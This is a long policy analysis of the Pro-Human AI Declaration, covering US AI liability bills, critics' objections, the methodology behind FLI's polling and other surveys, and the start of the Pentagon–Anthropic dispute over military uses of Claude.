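Investment advisers in the United States already owe their clients a duty of loyalty, and regulators apply the same duty to registered firms that give advice through software. AI Loyalty would therefore change little for them. It would matter much more for an unlicensed general chatbot that recommends shares or counsels a grieving person.

A loyal AI therapist would have to do things that cost its owner money. Human therapists are supposed to end treatment when the patient no longer benefits, but a company that charges by the month earns more if the patient stays. Under a loyalty requirement, the company could not train the system to prolong the relationship and would have to explain its financial interest before treatment began.

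Deciding when the duty starts is difficult. If a chatbot took on the duties of a doctor or lawyer whenever someone asked about a rash or a lease, companies might block such questions, and people who cannot afford a professional would be hurt most. A narrower law could apply only to products that companies sell as therapy or advice, or design to build the kind of relationship a client has with a therapist or adviser.

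The declaration assigns responsibility to developers and deployers and does not mention users. Other proposals divide responsibility differently. A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, would protect developers from many lawsuits unless they act recklessly. Professionals who use AI would be "ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make", NBC News reported. Pearson (2026), by contrast, would shield end users from negligence claims, arguing that AI is too complex and unpredictable for them.

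### The bills in Congress and the states

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main AI liability bills. Of these, the AI LEAD Act is the closest to the declaration. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, and a defect that makes it unreasonably dangerous.

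Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* adds that the bill would give people four years to sue, with extra protection for minors. It would also let people sue over harm that happened before the law passed, which the firm thinks may be unfair to companies. As of August 2026, the bill had not moved past introduction.

Blackburn's draft would go further, combining negligence, strict liability and warranty claims and covering financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as physical injury. It would also create criminal offenses for chatbots that solicit minors for sex or encourage self-harm, with fines of up to $100,000 per offense.

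Attacks by AI agents made company liability a more urgent issue in the autumn. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). A week later, the Democratic representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). In June, Trahan had helped write a bipartisan draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

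In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Durbin is retiring, and unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. They plan AI legislation that may clarify when companies are liable, but they have not settled on a bill, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Trump could veto whatever they pass.

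States have moved faster. In 2025, 38 of them enacted about 100 AI measures of all kinds, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This is almost exactly the No Liability Shield principle, and California enacted it before FLI released the declaration. Rhode Island did not pass a 2025 proposal that year to make developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using their systems.

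### Objections to wider liability

Opponents argue that the fear of lawsuits will discourage investment. In the 1980s, lawsuits drove several companies out of the American vaccine business, and in 1986 Congress set up a fund, financed by a small tax on each dose, to pay injured people without a trial. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* replies that liability standards let innovation and responsibility work together. Companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI while their liability was uncertain, so moderate rules seem unlikely to deter them. Unlimited liability for rare catastrophes might deter them, and a compensation fund would be one way to limit that liability.

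Small developers have a stronger complaint, because broad liability, like strict oversight, would be easier for large companies to afford. FLI's model bill partly addresses this by protecting small businesses from contracts that shift a big developer's liability onto them.

The bill does less for open-weight developers, who cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. They would escape liability only for unforeseeable changes, and they can expect some users to remove a model's safeguards. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product but exempt open-source software supplied noncommercially. A similar American exemption would protect volunteers but not companies such as Meta.

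The Trump administration thinks new rules are unnecessary. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, support holding developers financially responsible, but under existing law. Some of the declaration's principles repeat existing law, as the Air Canada case shows, but legal experts told Eastland that courts have few precedents on who pays for damage caused by AI agents or how careful developers must be. Without a statute, injured people would have to pay for the lawsuits that settle those questions.

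Project Liberty Institute signed with the reservation that some provisions on liability and competition needed elaboration, according to Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026). It did not reject any principle or specify which provisions it meant. The comment on competition is fair, since the principle "No AI Monopolies" contains no mechanism.

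The institute's parent organization, Project Liberty, promotes shared technical standards that would let people move their data and contacts between services. These standards could be one such mechanism. Project Liberty's interest in open networks may also explain the reservation about liability. Nobody owns an open network, so a court could struggle to decide who had "deployed" an AI agent that caused harm there.

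## The case against the declaration

Few critics have attacked the text of the declaration. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* summarized it without objection, and the critics Dawn mentioned at the launch opposed FLI's work in general. Opponents have mostly argued against the laws such a coalition wants, the people who fund its campaigns, and the fears behind it. Some of these arguments are older than the declaration.

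### Losing the race to China

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Donald Trump's AI adviser until late March 2026. In January he warned that pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race, and Fortune (2026) reported that he equated calls for better safety infrastructure with deliberately abandoning it. He remained influential after leaving the post. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he went on to co-chair the president's science council, whose members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

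Some critics argue that advanced AI will bring military and economic power, that China is close behind, and that American rules do not bind Beijing. If American companies have to wait for permission and Chinese companies don't, they say, the most powerful systems will still be built, but by companies that answer to the Chinese Communist Party.

How much of its lead a country gives up depends on when a rule applies. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and safety tests hold up each finished model for two months. If the developers work on the next model in the meantime, every release comes two months late and the lead settles at four months. If they instead need a two-month review before starting each model, and the review cannot overlap with work on the previous one, the delays add up and the lead is gone after three generations. The Independent Oversight principle calls for review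 before development, so the China argument applies strongly to it, and even more strongly to the prohibition on superintelligence and the ban on autonomous self-improvement.

Most of the other principles would do little to slow America in a race with China. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and its internet regulator makes companies pass a security assessment before they offer most chatbots to the public. In December 2025 the regulator also proposed limits on humanlike chatbots that foster emotional dependence. China's rules serve censorship as well as safety, but they make it hard to argue that labels or tests for companion apps would give China the lead. The two governments have also agreed on part of one principle. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

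The declaration's supporters disagree on how to deal with China. At FLI's Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026, Bernie Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Each plan is an answer to Sacks, since a treaty would slow both countries, while cutting off chips would slow China and give American regulators more time. But the two plans would be hard to pursue together, because Beijing would have less reason to trust a government that was trying to cripple China's AI industry.

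The two men also disagreed about who should act. Sanders wanted Congress to pass a law, while Bannon preferred executive action because legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while" (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). The declaration avoids both disputes, since it mentions neither China nor the branch of government that should carry out its demands.

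### The cost of being careful

Some opponents would reject strict rules even without competition from China. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", arguing that AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argues in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) that oil companies spent years stirring up fear of nuclear power. Countries built fewer reactors as a result and burned more fossil fuel, and the air pollution killed millions of people early. Nobody blames regulation for such deaths because no regulator caused them directly. Ng published this in March 2026, the same month as the declaration, but did not mention the declaration.

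Aguirre had already answered the general charge when he launched the Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign, saying in the announcement, "This campaign isn't anti-tech, it's pro-human." An essay in Compact, a political magazine, argues similarly from the right that the movement to limit AI is neither "pro-China" nor "anti-innovation" but a natural reaction to rapid change. Neither reply addresses Ng's example, which concerns the effects of rules rather than the motives of the people who want them. Aguirre's distinction between AI tools and AI that escapes control is a better answer if tools can deliver most of the benefits.

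Ng's position is closer to parts of the declaration than the title of his letter suggests. He wants to limit applications that harm people, whether or not they use AI, but not the development of the technology. Many of the declaration's principles on children, chatbots and professional advice concern applications. He disagrees with the signers mainly over the first theme, which would restrict what developers may build at all.

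He also supports federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, because he thinks one badly designed state law could stifle AI development in all 50 states. The White House had proposed preemption that week, and The National (2026) had earlier reported that the White House considered AI regulations unnecessarily burdensome for technology companies. Future of Life Institute (2026) called the proposal "just another handout to Big Tech". This dispute is about FLI's wider program, since Congress could carry out all 33 of the declaration's principles through federal law alone.

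### The charge that FLI manufactures fear

Sacks also claims that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" backed by $1 billion had turned Americans against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit chaired by the computer scientist Perry Metzger, also exists to oppose what it calls "the escalating panic around AI".

Ng makes the charge more specific. He cites a large British study that tested which messages alarm people about AI. Warnings of human extinction mostly failed, and warnings about war and the environment worked better. Warnings about job losses and harm to children also moved people to act. Ng respects anyone who sincerely fears extinction, but he objects to groups that search for whatever message works and then spread it.

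That could describe FLI, which began with concerns about catastrophe and now runs advertisements about families and jobs. Advocates have had research that could guide such a change. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and damaged relationships.

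The declaration is a poor example of what Ng describes. FLI polled voters on the principles in February, after the participants in New Orleans had settled the text. The declaration also leaves out autonomous weapons and the environment, which FLI would probably have included if it had picked subjects for their power to alarm people. The unions, churches and parents' groups had their own reasons for signing, and most had raised these concerns before they worked with FLI.

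FLI's opponents are also well funded. Innovation Council Action, a group with strong ties to the Trump administration, announced in March that it would spend at least $100 million in 2026, more than twice FLI's total spending in 2025. Part of that money was meant to promote the White House's plan to block state AI laws, according to a New York Times article quoted by Currier (2026), in *New Political Group to Push Trump's A.I. Agenda in Midterms*. This makes FLI's money a weak explanation for public distrust of AI, though it doesn't refute Sacks, since both sides can be well funded.

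### Speech, permission and small companies

Civil-liberties critics have a stronger case against the wording. Bot-or-Not Labeling has no exception for satire or art. In 2024, after Christopher Kohls used a cloned voice to parody a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, California passed a narrower law that restricted deceptive AI content about elections and allowed parody only with a prominent label. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October. He found that the required label would have filled the whole screen on a video like Kohls's.

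American courts are even more suspicious of rules that require permission in advance. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a mathematician challenged rules that made him get a government license before publishing encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the software's source code was speech and the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case, so it is not a precedent. But a developer who wanted to publish a model's weights could make the same argument. It would be strongest against Independent Oversight, which gives reviewers power to "prohibit", and weaker against the principle on testing chatbots, because that principle does not require anyone's approval.

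Limits on emotional design raise a harder question under the First Amendment. The principle against behavioral addiction would forbid AI systems from causing compulsive use through "sycophantic validation", among other things. Novelists and salesmen can legally use flattery, and free-speech groups such as the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression argue that the First Amendment also protects what people create and receive through AI. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the state's studies showed only a correlation between the games and aggression. The evidence that companion chatbots harm children has a similar weakness.

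The signers' best reply is the distinction the judge drew in Garcia's lawsuit between a chatbot's design and the ideas it expresses. A law against notifications that lure a child back at midnight would be easier to defend than a law against a chatbot saying "I missed you".

Another objection is that the declaration could lead to age checks. It does not mention them, but companies can hardly give children special protection without some idea of who is a child. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes the GUARD Act partly because adults would have to prove their age too, which threatens their privacy.

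Not all free-speech advocates oppose regulation. In February 2025, *AI Summit* by ARTICLE 19, an international group that defends free expression, called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "questionable premise" that benefits the industry.

Free-market critics add that strict rules protect the largest companies. Ng accuses big AI companies of exaggerating the dangers so that governments will restrict the free, open-source models that compete with theirs. The declaration's comparison of chatbots to drugs gives this objection some support. A 2020 study by the health economist Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated the median cost of developing a new drug at nearly $1 billion, including failures. Chatbot tests would be far cheaper, but a trial large enough to detect a small rise in suicidal thoughts could still cost more than a five-person startup can afford.

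Legislators can reduce this problem by setting thresholds. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a threshold works less well for chatbots. Character Technologies was a young startup when Sewell Setzer used its app, and would presumably have been exempt.

### Superintelligence as a distraction

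Left-wing criticism of FLI goes back to the 2023 pause letter. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, researchers whose work the letter had cited, replied that it dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored existing harms. They listed worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. The title of New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* reflects a related suspicion, that alarm about all-powerful machines also advertises the companies that build them.

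The declaration answers much of that criticism. One principle names superintelligence, and perhaps five others are mainly about systems more capable than today's. One theme covers the concentration of power, and the labeling principle covers synthetic media. The text never mentions extinction. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) complains that a documentary gave baseless claims about AI the same standing as expert opinion, so its complaint would apply more to some of FLI's other work than to the declaration.

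Critics on the left have a stronger case when they object to the declaration's omissions, which include copyright and discrimination, a central concern of AI critics long before chatbots. The declaration also does nothing for the low-paid workers who label training data. Still, it was signed by Meredith Whittaker, who argued in 2023 that the corporations controlling AI were a bigger danger than conscious machines.

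Some progressives think the left has made the opposite mistake. Bracy's *The Critics are Right* discusses the writer Dan Kagan-Kans's argument that the left has dismissed AI as "fancy autocomplete" and so ceded the subject to a populist right that takes it seriously, and her title suggests she agrees. On that view, progressives who stay out of coalitions like FLI's would give up influence over an issue voters already care about.

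### Bannon's signature

Rice and Weingarten's signatures beside Bannon's may improve his reputation more than they advance regulation, though no prominent critic on the left seems to have published a detailed case against signing alongside him. The declaration promises to "preserve self-governance" and warns of "authoritarian interests", which presents its signatories, including Bannon, as people defending democracy. He used his show to promote the false claim that Trump had won the 2020 election, and in 2024 he went to prison for defying a subpoena from the congressional committee investigating the attack on the Capitol. In 2025 he pleaded guilty to defrauding donors to a private border wall.

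FLI presents the alliance as an advantage. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was "the only issue" on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". That is only partly true, as the September meeting showed. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) also describes their policy proposals as far apart. Weingarten joined because opponents can press the government for the same laws without liking each other. That reason is more convincing because it doesn't require them to agree on anything else.

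The objection applies less to Bannon's signature than to FLI's events. He is one of more than 900 individual signatories, and he already had a large audience. Sharing a program with Sanders is closer to an endorsement, though Sanders called Trump's ignorance about AI "truly embarrassing" in his own speech.

### A text that binds nobody

People who share the declaration's aims can still doubt that it will achieve much. Nguyen, whose article was largely sympathetic, wrote that what the movement would look like in practice "remains unclear", or is at least hard to turn into election results. Schneier, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, finds philosophical merit in arguments that AI offends human dignity or authenticity but thinks they have little political force. He would rather frame the debate around populism and institutions. Much of the declaration's third theme rests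 on the kind of argument he considers politically weak, although its demands about children may be an exception.

Almost anyone can also claim the label "pro-human". Before FLI released the declaration, Tech Policy Press had published a critique of "empty humanism" in AI policy. Even Sacks, in a 2025 post rejecting predictions of doom and mass unemployment, imagined an AI economy that Fortune (2025) described as "fundamentally human-driven".

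Mustafa Suleyman's signature is the best evidence for this criticism. In November 2025 he announced that Microsoft was forming a team to pursue what he called "humanist superintelligence", which would be carefully limited and stay under human control. A few months later, he signed a declaration that would prohibit the development of superintelligence. He may believe that his project is too limited to count, or that Microsoft should stop if Congress ever passed such a law. Either way, signing did not require him to change anything, because the declaration has no deadline, monitor or penalty for signers who ignore it.

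Weingarten saw the declaration only as a first step and never expected it to enforce itself. FLI's model liability bill would put one of its themes into law, and Sanders said in September that he and Representative Greg Casar would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. The criticism is correct about the declaration's wording, but whatever the wording, a legislature would have to provide the enforcement.

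### How the AI companies responded

None of the leading AI companies seems to have published a reply to the declaration. They had little reason to write one. FLI had kept them out of the drafting, the text names no company, and arguing publicly against protecting children or keeping people in control would have been embarrassing. Suleyman and the signers from Google and Meta signed as individuals, which does not commit their employers.

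The industry's political spending is more revealing, although it began before the declaration and is not a response to it. Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the backers of Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes candidates who favor strict AI laws. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards. At the September assembly, Sanders challenged AI executives to stop funding campaigns against people "who are fighting for serious guardrails on AI", Curi reported.

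By then some executives had moved away from the White House's position. CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026) noted that the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown while Trump wanted to speed up. Their calls weaken the claim that only outsiders who misunderstand the technology want limits on it. However, executives may want a slowdown to avoid blame or hold back smaller rivals, and they can support one without accepting the declaration's prohibition.

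## Does the public support it? The poll released with the declaration

The 94% approval in New Orleans came from people FLI had invited. To find out whether voters agreed with them, FLI commissioned a poll from Tavern Research, which questioned 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026. FLI published the results with the declaration in March.

At least 66% of voters polled agreed with each principle. This is good evidence that most voters want AI regulated, but weaker evidence that they want these particular rules, because few of the questions gave them a reason to say no.

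### How the poll worked

Tavern found its respondents through web panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, usually for a small reward. Such a sample isn't random, so pollsters correct it by weighting. If it has too few young men, for example, each young man's answers count for more. Tavern weighted by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. According to the Future of Life Institute, it also weighted people by how they did on attention checks, which included questions about fictional politicians and policies, since people who give opinions on these probably aren't reading carefully.

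Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the wording of each poll question and the overall results. In the first six questions, respondents chose between opposing statements. Five of these questions each covered one theme of the declaration, and the other combined all five.

| Subject | Chose the declaration's side | Chose the rival side | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | 77% | 11% | 12% |
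| Concentrated power | 69% | 16% | 15% |
| Children and relationships | 73% | 15% | 11% |
| Liberty, data and AI personhood | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Company responsibility | 72% | 15% | 13% |
| All five themes together | 80% | 10% | 10% |

The question behind the 80% result covered children, privacy, monopoly and liability as well as human control, though the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* presents it as a choice of "human control over speed". A voter who cared about only one of these issues had a reason to pick the declaration's side. Overall, 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters chose that side. On control alone, the result was nearly as lopsided, at 77% to 11%.

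Respondents then rated the principles one at a time, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". On criminal penalties for executives, 77% agreed and 12% disagreed. On prohibiting superintelligence, 69% agreed, 9% disagreed and 24% were not sure. Agreement was lowest for shared prosperity (67%), democratic authority (66%) and AI loyalty (66%). Nguyen called the 69% for the statement against monopolies the poll's worst result, but it was the lowest only among the paired statements.

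### The margin of error

For a random sample of n people and a result near 50%, the usual margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n)

A random sample of 1,004 people would have a margin of error of ±3.1 percentage points. FLI states a margin of ±4.7, which is what a random sample of about 435 people would have. The margin is presumably larger because of weighting, which makes a poll less precise by counting some people's answers much more than others'.

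Harris and Trump voters each made up slightly less than half of the sample, and the margin of error for a group half the sample's size is about ±6.6 points. The 16-point gap between them is still too wide to be due to chance. FLI understates the difference when it describes Harris voters' support as "slightly stronger", but a majority of each group clearly chose the declaration's side.

Other pollsters lost less precision to weighting. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which used nearly the same sample size and method as Tavern, has a margin of error of ±4.2 points, the same as a random sample of about 540 people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults and had a margin of ±3.48 points, the same as a random sample of about 790. Tavern probably either started with a sample less representative of the electorate or gave lower weights to more people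 for inattention.

None of this matters much when the result is 80% to 10%. A bigger worry is that the margin of error covers only random sampling error. People who answer online surveys for rewards may feel differently about technology from those who don't, and weighting by age or past vote corrects for this only to the extent that the difference correlates with age or past vote.

### Which principle was the most popular?

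In the press release for the declaration, Hardin wrote that the most popular principle was that humanity must remain in control of AI, with 83% of respondents agreeing. He put the principle against exploiting children second, with 77%. Both percentages are correct, but the ranking is wrong. More people, 85%, agreed that humans should be able to understand, guide, limit and override AI systems. The principles on an off-switch and on honest claims about AI's abilities also got 83%, and the one on exploiting children tied for sixth.

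Hardin apparently took the percentages from the ratings but the order from the poll's last question, which asked people which of two principles they supported more. Human control got 70% on that question and the principle on exploiting children got 69%. The toplines include no explanation of these figures, but they are almost certainly the share of matchups that each principle won, since all 33 average almost exactly 50%.

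The matchups are more informative than the ratings, because a person can agree with all 33 principles but has to choose between two in a matchup. The prohibition on superintelligence, FLI's main demand since October 2025, won only 43% of its matchups and tied for 25th place. All six principles on concentrated power won less than half, and democratic authority came last with 30%. The other principle on children and the one on personal data each won 65%, and criminal penalties for executives won 60%. A low score suggests that voters would give up a principle before others, but it doesn't mean they oppose it.

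The order of the questions probably affected the ratings. Tavern asked about honest claims twice in identical words, because the version of the declaration used in New Orleans listed that principle under two themes. Agreement fell from 83% to 76% the second time, while strong disagreement rose from 1% to 8%. In the last 21 ratings, between 6% and 10% of respondents strongly disagreed with each principle. That includes 8% who strongly disagreed that companies must not be allowed to exploit children, though hardly anybody really opposes that principle.

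If people rated the principles in the order the toplines list them, some had probably stopped reading before the later ones. This would have favored the principles on human control, which came first, and the later principles are probably more popular than their ratings suggest.

### Were the questions fair?

The rival statements describe real positions. On control, the rival statement calls for keeping AI safe through good engineering, close monitoring of systems in use and quick fixes, an approach many engineers favor. On liability, it proposes safe harbors, rules that protect companies from lawsuits if they meet certain standards. Some members of Congress want similar protections.

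But the rival statements are harder to like. They use technical words such as "compute" and "inference", while the declaration's statements refer to family, friends and faith. The rival statements also leave out the critics' best arguments. None of the six mentions China, and the closest any comes to mentioning new medicines or lives saved is a vague reference to "the benefits AI could bring". An opponent such as David Sacks or Andrew Ng would surely have written them differently.

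A respondent could also agree with both sides of some pairs. For example, a parent could want an AI tutor for a child and want the law to protect children from manipulative chatbots. If forced to choose, most parents would pick protection, and the poll would count them as rejecting the case for tutors.

The ratings questions offered no opposing view. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, especially when agreeing means giving nothing up. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports a poll in which over 90% said it was important to establish guardrails for AI. Given that result, it's hard to think of a reasonable-sounding safeguard that most people would oppose.

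The poll's wording also differs from the declaration's in places. The declaration requires review before development only for highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious". Tavern left out that condition, so the 77% who agreed endorsed a broader rule than the signers did. The poll does not seem to have defined superintelligence, which may be why so many people were unsure about it.

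### When people have to choose

The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, tested how voters respond when offered alternatives. In June 2026 it asked 1,007 likely voters whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. When the question offered no alternative, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed, stronger support than FLI's poll found.

The same people then had to choose between policies for the most advanced AI:

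| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a temporary ban | 66% to 21% |

The ban would have stopped companies from building anything more powerful than today's systems until research proved it safe. That is stricter than the declaration's prohibition, which applies only to superintelligence, so the 21% does not directly measure support for the declaration. It does show that many people who prefer a ban to nothing would rather have strict rules than a ban, an option FLI's poll did not offer. The AI Policy Institute says support for the ban looks like "a refusal of the unregulated alternative".

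The institute found the same pattern with data centers. Support for a local ban was 57% when the alternative was a data center with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with guardrails.

Other polls show a similar mix of views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In September, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about Sanders and Casar's proposal to pause advanced AI until a new regulator is in place and to ban superintelligence. More than two-thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams. In late October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

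Fox News tested the argument about China that FLI had left out. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly and stay ahead of countries like China. So merely mentioning China doesn't change most voters' minds, but they might answer differently if they believed that caution would make America lose its lead, as Sacks claims.

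There is also some evidence that people value human involvement for its own sake. A question about medical scans in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% wanted to rely on the AI alone, 81% wanted both, and 14% wanted only the human, even though that would mean less accuracy. This comes closer than any of FLI's questions to measuring what people would give up for human control.

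### Where the 95% came from

Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence comes from an earlier survey than the February poll. That survey, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), polled 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

Five percent of respondents wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible", and 64% wanted nobody to develop it until it was proven safe, or ever. About 31% chose neither position. Tegmark evidently counted them as opponents of a race. They didn't ask for a race, but they didn't reject superintelligence either. Some may have wanted steady development with ordinary rules, and others may have had no opinion.

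Tegmark has also stated the claim in reverse, telling The Blaze that "less than 5%" of Americans want such a race. That matches the survey much better, except for the words "less than".

The 2025 survey was in some ways more careful than the February poll. It explained terms such as "superhuman AI" before asking about them, and it asked about benefits as well as risks. Its 64% figure is close to the 69% who agreed with the prohibition in February, although the questions differed and one survey covered all adults while the other covered likely voters.

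### What independent pollsters found

Pollsters with no stake in the declaration have found similar views. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February, the same week as Tavern's poll. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. An AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

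Public opinion of AI was already negative in 2025 and has since become somewhat more negative. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Pew Research Center (2026) found smaller changes. In June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, compared with 50% and 10% a year earlier.

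FLI is also right that the concern crosses party lines. In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, though Democrats were much more likely to be very concerned. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 89% of Harris voters and 84% of Trump voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The gap between Harris and Trump voters was much larger on FLI's combined question. The two questions differ in many ways, but FLI's mentioned liability and concentrated power, on which the parties have long disagreed.

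People are less sure who should regulate AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should decide how superhuman AI develops, scientific organizations and government regulators ranked above the companies building it.

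The parties also split over working with other countries. In a May 2026 poll by Fox News (2026), large majorities of both parties put protecting the public interest first. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. Sanders and Bannon disagree about China in a similar way.

### How much do voters care?

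Tavern did not ask voters how important AI was to them compared with prices, health care or immigration. A voter who agrees with all 33 principles could still choose a candidate who opposes them, because of that candidate's position on taxes. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that prediction doesn't show how they rank AI among their own concerns.

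An NBC News poll from March 2026, reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), gives a better idea of how voters saw AI as a party issue before the midterm elections. Asked which party was better at handling AI, 20% of voters said Republicans and 19% said Democrats. Another 33% said neither was good at it, and 24% said they were about the same. On every other issue in the poll, more voters preferred one party or the other. Most voters did not yet connect their opinions about AI with a choice between the parties.

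## Who should set the limits? The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the lack of federal law

Most voters want limits on AI but have little confidence in either the government or the companies to set them. In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over which of them could decide how the military uses AI. The New Orleans participants had settled the declaration's text by 28 January, about a month before the dispute peaked. FLI released the declaration on 4 March, the same day Anthropic received formal notice that the Pentagon considered the company a risk to national security.

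### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon, which now officially calls itself the Department of War, adopted Claude in 2024. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, describes them as bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

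In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Under such a term, the military could use Claude for anything the law did not forbid, even if Anthropic objected. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept the term.

Amodei refused a day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each ban. He thought fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved, might one day prove critical to national defense. However, he objected that current AI was too unreliable to run them. He had offered to help the Pentagon make it more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

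Amodei's objection to domestic mass surveillance would hold even if the technology worked perfectly. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a detailed picture of every American's life. Amodei argued that this was legal only because the law had not caught up. The House voted in 2024 to stop agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never passed the bill.

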